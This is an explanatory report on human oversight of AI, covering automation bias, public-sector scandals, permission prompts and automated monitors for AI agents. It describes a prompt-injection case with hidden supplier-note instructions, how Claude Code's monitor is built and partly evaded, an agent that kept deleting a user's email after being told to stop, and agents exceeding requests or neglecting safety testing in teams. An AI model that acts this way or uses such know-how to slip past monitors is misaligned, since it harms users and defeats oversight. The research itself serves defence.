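*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI and describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't establish why GPT-4 helped the doctors so little.

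Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the earlier analysis makes people look worse than they are. They reexamined its 74 papers and found that the typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session without ever learning which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

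People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when there was feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly worse when there was none (*g* = −0.17), though the uncertainty ranges for both figures include zero. The contrast was clearer when the AI explained its advice (*g* = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). But none of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so something else about the ten papers with feedback could explain their better results.

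If oversight depends mainly on feedback, hiring is a bad setting for it. A recruiter may find out within months that someone they hired can't do the job, but almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed raised the same problem.

People and AI can also work well together when neither sees the other's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases in which combining diagnoses from medical professionals and AI models gave the most accurate results. The researchers combined the answers statistically, so no doctor could defer to the AI. The result is good evidence that people and AI make different mistakes, but not that a doctor who has already seen the AI's answer will notice its errors.

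### Why catch rates vary

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, though less than one might hope. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

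| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong (catch rate) | Errors after review, if the AI is wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 29% |

The last column applies the error formula from the previous section. The AI's suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the 40 test cases, so only the most experienced radiologists improved on them, and only slightly. All three groups also gave a different answer from the AI in about a fifth of the cases where its suggestion was correct. If the AI had been wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the radiologists had behaved the same way, even the best group would have raised the error rate to about 20 per cent.

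The specialists might well have behaved differently in a hospital, because the experiment's suggestions were fake and far less reliable than a real product's would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. The experiment shows that specialists are susceptible to wrong advice, but its catch rates don't apply to hospitals.

Reviewers can also overlook problems that an AI system fails to flag. Sánchez reports a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small and its images included an unusually high number of AI errors, but unmarked images may have reassured readers who would otherwise have searched harder.

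Other research suggests that experts do better on work they know. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Most of the nine tested either online workers with no stake in the result or people with specialist training on unfamiliar tasks, such as medical students labelling the topics of articles. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did their own kind of task, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

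This is encouraging for workplaces, but it comes from comparing a few very different studies. The experts with realistic tasks also had more reason to care about the answers, so the effects of expertise and motivation are hard to separate. The radiologists were also experts doing their own kind of task, yet they accepted many wrong suggestions. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference among Wilson's participants, although most had little or none.

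General knowledge about AI may not be enough for reviewers to catch its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial didn't include untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

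In another experiment that Sánchez cites, bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Replacing the AI with a confident colleague would therefore not solve the whole problem.

People rely more on AI when difficult cases leave them unsure. Ziadeh and Knoche report more reliance when a task involves more variables and when the evidence conflicts. When a university applicant is obviously strong or weak, people may ignore the AI's recommendation. Reviewers therefore rely on the software most in borderline cases, where an independent judgement would be most useful.

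Time pressure makes it harder to form such a judgement. Everyone in Wilson's experiment had the same four minutes, so it can't show how much harder. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied the time and found that people with longer to think were less likely to stick with an AI's wrong answer.

Rare errors are also harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Experiments on oversight usually include many AI errors, because they would otherwise need thousands of cases. A recruiter whose tool is wrong about one CV in a hundred may therefore be less alert than a participant in an experiment.

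People can also fail to recognise frequent errors if each of them sees only a few cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't judge the model's overall performance.

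### Mammography and colonoscopy

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish breast screening trial with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned half the women to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read the images and helped them detect suspicious areas.

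Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Sánchez adds that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would appear between screening rounds, which would suggest that the new method had missed them. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer of these cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided before the trial to count the new method as no worse if the upper end of that range was below 20 per cent more, so it passed.

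The trial tested how well the whole arrangement performed, which a hospital needs to know before adopting it. It did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI or how many people died from breast cancer, and it covered only one country's programme and one AI system.

Sánchez suggests that such tasks suit AI support because the system points to a specific place that a doctor can quickly inspect. To check a complete diagnosis, a doctor has to repeat much of the reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it. If it is right, a CV score is a poor form of advice, because a recruiter can't tell from the number 57 where to look.

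A 2025 colonoscopy study raised the concern that doctors could become worse at working without AI. Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without AI in the three months after.

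A fall of six percentage points could mean missed cancers later. But the study had no comparison group of centres that continued without AI, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. Differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the Swedish trial's results, because so many women were randomly assigned.

A newer study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The team counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

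| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Their unadjusted rate was also higher after they had AI than before, but adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy removed almost all of that difference. The results for experienced doctors make a decline as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one.

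The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think any loss of skill may be temporary. The two studies counted different growths, and neither had a comparison group. Some of the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in its last phase.

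### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed most of the human checking. The software did simple arithmetic and was not AI, but the consequences are relevant to any automated decision. From 2015, the welfare agency used it to compare the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Staff had previously investigated mismatches and could ask employers for pay details. Under Robodebt, the agency instead asked recipients to explain the mismatch, and if they didn't, the software often spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

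This produced false debts for people with irregular earnings. If a woman lived on benefits with no earnings for half the year, then found a job that paid A$2,000 a fortnight, the software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. That included the fortnights when she had correctly reported earning nothing, so it would demand some of her benefits back. Anyone who looked at her payslips could have seen the mistake.

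In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on such averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million for 470,000 debts. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023.

Keeping the reviewers would have prevented many individual errors, but it would not have made the averaging lawful. Before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice that it would need new legislation. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer with no power to stop the scheme, warned the department's leadership in 2017 that it was raising false debts. The scheme continued for more than two years after her warning.

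The Dutch tax authority kept human reviewers but withheld the information they needed. Its software gave applications for childcare benefits a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no explanation of why the software had flagged a family. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised the score.

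An official who doesn't know that nationality contributed to a score can't disregard nationality's effect on it. The official may also assume that a flagged family did something wrong and treat a missing signature as confirmation. A random mix of flagged and unflagged files would have made that assumption less tempting.

The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay large sums, often over small mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software was only part of the cause. Officials had started some of the fraud investigations themselves, and the authority read the law so strictly that a minor error could lead to a demand to repay the whole year's benefit. Better-informed reviewers might have spared many families from suspicion, but they would still have had to apply that strict reading to the rest.

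### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system causes harm, people may blame the nearest human even if that person could have done little to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator absorbs the blame in the same way, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Green makes a similar point about policy in discussing the Detroit facial recognition case.

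In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

Uber's safety driver was clearly at fault, and she could have braked. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. American accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers who grow complacent. People tend to miss rare errors when they watch a car that almost always drives correctly.

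In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. If only one of them made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more than the machine.

This supports part of Elish's idea. But the people in these stories had a real chance to prevent the crash, so the experiment doesn't show that outsiders also blame someone with hardly any control. An operator without a meaningful choice may feel little connection to an accident, as in the drone experiment described earlier, while others may still put most of the blame on them.

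Sánchez points out that a doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for a misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. According to an opinion article Sánchez cites, by September 2026 the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

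## Ways to improve human review, and the oversight of AI agents

Warning reviewers that AI makes mistakes is easy but unreliable. Despite a warning, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment relied on biased software as much as others relied on the fair version. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments. In two of them, a warning helped people resist wrong suggestions. In the third, participants still followed the AI's wrong suggestions while they could see them, but they copied its bias less once they worked alone.

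Changing the form of the advice may work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged a description of the case, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased. A CV tool could likewise show "no job listed since 2020" instead of a score of 57, though recruiters would need longer for each CV.

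### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An employer could also make recruiters read the CV and record a decision before seeing the AI's score. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before accepting the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but mostly among people who enjoy mental effort. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three such measures did not reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into judgements of psychiatric violence risk. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

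In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants gave their own answer first and saw the AI's only if the two differed. When the AI was wrong, 74 per cent of first answers contradicted it, and participants kept 84 per cent of those correct answers, a catch rate of about 62 per cent. When the AI was right, 11 per cent of first answers contradicted it, and participants kept 41 per cent of those wrong answers, a false override rate of about 4 per cent. By the formula used earlier, review at these rates reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than 6.5 per cent of cases. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants who saw the AI's advice in the usual way.

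*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, gives even less support for forming a judgement before seeing the AI's opinion. Clinicians scored 75 per cent without AI, 82 per cent when they consulted it after forming their own view, and 85 per cent when they saw its opinion first. Chance could explain the three-point difference, but those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so clinicians who kept to their first judgement may often have been wrong.

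Judging first therefore suits tools that are often wrong and decisions where a missed error does serious harm. With a very accurate tool, it may only slow people down. It also doesn't save reviewers any time, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people found the most effective versions frustrating.

### Recruiters who search after seeing the AI's list

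Recruiters can also look at the AI's suggestions first and then search for themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list or skip it, and then search the database themselves. The database hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

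The study divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a lower ratio means recruiters were less likely to contact women than men.

| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's to men's contact rate |
|---|---|
| AI alone, if recruiters had contacted its top suggestions | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
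| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found in their own search | 0.88 |

The mixed process produced the fairest lists, mostly because of the recruiters' own searches. The recruiters had removed some of the skew from the AI's suggestions, but a recruiter who can only approve or reject suggestions cannot add the women the software left out.

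Recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, partly based on the job's industry and difficulty, so differences between jobs may explain some of the result. The AI's top suggestions were already slightly fairer for the jobs where recruiters used them (0.71) than for all jobs (0.70). The study also doesn't show whether recruiters contacted the best candidates, or who got the job. It is good evidence that human involvement can reduce a tool's bias in real work, but weaker evidence that using the tool makes recruiters fairer.

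### Sending fewer cases to people

Reviewers with too many cases can do better by reading fewer cases more carefully. The supermarket's four recruiters have 24 hours a day between them for 1,200 applications. If they read only the 240 about which the tool is least certain, they have six minutes for each instead of 72 seconds. Suppose those 240 contain half of the tool's 60 errors, and the extra time lets the recruiters catch 80 per cent of the errors they see while wrongly overriding 2 per cent of the correct results. They would correct 24 errors and add about four, leaving 40. In the earlier calculation, 17 recruiters who read every CV and caught 40 per cent of errors left 59.

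The weakness is that nobody sees the 30 errors the tool was confident about. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found this problem in software that sorts an AI agent's tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting files. In a simulation where users banned one category at a time, the software failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in the banned category. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced this only to 11 per cent, and raised the share of harmless tools that the software stopped or queried from 4 to 7 per cent.

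An employer should also send people a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident, along with any case where a mistake would do serious harm. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI was used to assign each image to one or two human readers, so a person read even the images it rated low-risk.

### Planted errors, audits and second reviewers

To do these calculations, an employer needs to know what share of errors its recruiters catch. It can measure this by mixing in CVs with scores it knows to be wrong, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. It should also include some CVs with correct scores, to measure how often recruiters wrongly override them. If recruiters correct 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent. If they correct 80 of 200,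 the range narrows to about 33 to 47 per cent.

Planting errors mainly measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. It may also help them catch more, because people are better at spotting things they see often, but that benefit is unproven for AI review. The drawbacks are modest if the planted CVs look real and no email goes out to an invented applicant.

Audits of real decisions need to cover agreements as well as overrides. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the recruiter overrode the tool 39 times and was wrong 19 times. A manager who audited only the overrides might tell the recruiter to stop interfering, but the 30 errors the recruiter missed are all among the 961 agreements. A random sample of 100 agreements would contain only about three of these errors, so the manager would have to keep sampling for months. The auditor should also judge each CV without seeing the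 tool's score or the recruiter's decision.

A second reviewer can help a lot or make things worse, depending on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The next table uses a hypothetical case in which the tool makes errors on 50 of 1,000 applicants, and each reviewer, working independently, catches 40 per cent of those errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the tool's correct results.

| Rule | Catch rate | Errors left | CV readings |
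|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 49 | 1,000 |
| Either of two reviewers can override | 64% | 56 | 2,000 |
| Both reviewers must agree to override | 16% | 42 | 2,000 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 35% | 34 | about 2,060 |

The rule with the highest catch rate leaves the most errors because it also doubles the false overrides. Adding a third reviewer only for disagreements gives the best result here and takes little more work than using two. Real reviewers will gain less if they share the same prejudices or see the same misleading score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, lists second opinions among the measures with positive effects, but such experiments don't show how two tired recruiters would perform at work.

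### Time, authority and appeals

All these measures depend on reviewers having enough time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. The bias occurred in only about 7 per cent of cases, so the study could have missed an effect on frequency.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. This is another reason to make overruling the tool as easy as agreeing with it, for example by not requiring a written report only for overrides.

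Long hours of checking are hard to sustain, even with a good interface. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but no change to the interface removed their doubt about their impact. The study is small, but it gives employers a good reason to tell reviewers what happened after they reported a problem.

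Reviewers also need authority to stop the system, which Colleen Taylor lacked when she warned about Robodebt. The supermarket could let any recruiter pause rejection emails for an hour without a manager's permission, and without a penalty for a false alarm. The delay would do applicants very little harm.

Appeals can catch errors that the reviewers missed, but only if the affected person suspects one. Suppose 36 of the tool's 60 daily errors are wrongful rejections. If 2 per cent of those applicants appeal, the supermarket hears fewer than one appeal a day, and even if a quarter appeal, it hears only nine. Nobody appeals against a wrongful invitation to interview. So appeals will barely raise the overall catch rate, but they can provide facts that no reviewer had, such as why someone spent six years at home. A rise in successful appeals is also a warning that something has gone wrong with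 the tool.

### Why people stop reading permission prompts

AI agents make the shortage of reviewers' time much worse. A CV tool produces one score per applicant, whereas an agent that books a trip may read emails, compare flights, pay for one and write to a hotel. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, in which the agent describes its next action and waits for the user to allow or deny it.

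Until recently, overseeing AI agents mainly concerned programmers, according to a February 2026 Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But Yan points out that consumer agents increasingly buy things, send messages and delete files for people with no technical background.

The most detailed figures on approval prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command.

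A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative, so the exact figures may not apply to programmers protecting their own work. Still, a safeguard that performs this badly in a test seems unlikely to be reliable in use.

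Some approval prompts also give people too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved users who had let the agent do everything without asking, and 31 involved uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

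A harmless-looking action can also complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, whom the user has approved, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full invoices.

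The researchers gave 80 people one of four kinds of prompt, and each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
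| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped people catch harmful requests, but the two fullest prompts took at least twice as long to read. People did better with the summary of consequences than with the log, though the difference in harmful approvals could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Reviewing an agent's 200 actions at 33 seconds each would also take a user 110 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task by hand.

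### Limits, escalation and a working stop control

The simplest alternative is to limit what an agent can access. An AI travel agent could have access to one email folder and a payment card with a €500 limit, and no ability to delete anything. These limits work even when nobody is monitoring the agent. Companies also have a legal reason to set them, since some laws already stop them from blaming an agent's autonomy. But strict limits take work to maintain, because every new task may need a new permission. They also don't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside the permitted workspace.

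Within those limits, the agent can ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as paying, publishing or permanently deleting. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could reverse an action. Designers can also make more actions reversible, for instance by moving deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. People seem to use their judgement when a question is worth considering. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although they may have rejected many plans because they were poor rather than dangerous.

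Users might prefer to set standing rules, but most put off the decision. Yan asked 113 Americans without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
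| The user, for every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| An AI check, which passed some actions to the user | 53.9% | 10 |
| The user's own rules: allow, ask or never | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Participants chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions those rules referred to them. The AI check referred all seven of these actions to the user, but people approved 46 per cent of them. Escalation to a person can therefore fail even when the software refers the right cases. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, as most approved an unrequested call to the airport. The participants also had no real money or privacy at stake.

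An automated monitor can also block actions on its own and involve a person only when the agent gets stuck. Claude Code's auto mode works like this, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. A fast filter checks riskier actions, and a slower model rechecks whatever the filter flags. If the slower model flags the action too, the action is blocked and the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

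In Anthropic's March tests, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. Adding the slower model cut this to 0.4 per cent, but the two together let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. In the August experiment, the monitor blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands.

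Activity records let people reconstruct what an agent did, as long as separate software writes them rather than the agent. They prevent little unless a person or program reads them promptly, as the false murder tip in Philadelphia showed. Hossain and colleagues used such records to trace the source of each file's contents. Their monitor detected 89 per cent of 120 harmful steps, and when it could block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43 to 5 per cent.

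A stop control must work even if the agent does not cooperate. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A working control would cut off the agent's access to email and payment accounts, cancel its queued actions and stop any other agents it had started. People should test the control regularly, because they may have only seconds to use it.

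### When agents work in teams

When a company divides a task between several AI agents, each can assume that another is handling safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

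Either a single agent did the whole job, or a team did, with a manager agent dividing the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team built it. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, but five points or less with two of the weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from the team's results on a different task.

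The researchers then used another model to examine the agents' records. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software on real data, so they found fewer dangerous failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Agents often stayed within their own part of the job. These differences accounted for about 84 per cent of the average safety gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

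The researchers had agents review one another's work, opened a group chat, and told every programmer to take responsibility for the safety of the whole system, but these added checks did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, with power to change any part of the software, worked better. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was most reliable. The lead restored testing and repairs, while the specification seemed to make the agents more cautious in their own work.

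This result fits the view of Gaube and colleagues that organisations should explicitly assign tasks and responsibilities to each human overseer. The evidence on agents is limited, because the study tested only Anthropic's Claude models and its tasks deliberately forced a choice between safety and another goal. But naming a safety lead takes so little effort that organisations could try it before anyone repeats the study with other models.

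### Whether an AI monitor shares the agent's mistakes

If the monitor and the agent learned from similar data, the monitor may rate the same dangerous action as reasonable. An attacker's hidden instructions might also mislead both. A monitor that catches most ordinary mistakes could therefore still miss the most important ones.

Anthropic replies that its monitor does a different job and sees different information. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for an action's approval, and instructions hidden in a web page never reach the monitor directly. The monitor performed worse when Anthropic let it read this extra material.

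That addresses the worry about persuasion well, but only partly addresses the worry about shared judgement. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it, which is the same mistake an overeager agent makes. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

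Human approval would not necessarily catch the commands that a monitor misses. In the experiment with planted commands, the monitor blocked 937 of 1,053, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so the testers and the monitor tended to miss the same commands.

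Fixed rules are a better backup against the worst outcomes, because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of what the user meant. For example, a company can forbid an agent to send passwords outside its network, even if the user seems to have asked for it. It can also use a monitor from a different developer and hire outsiders to look for blind spots. When the British firm Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's monitor, Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it, and the share of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 per cent.
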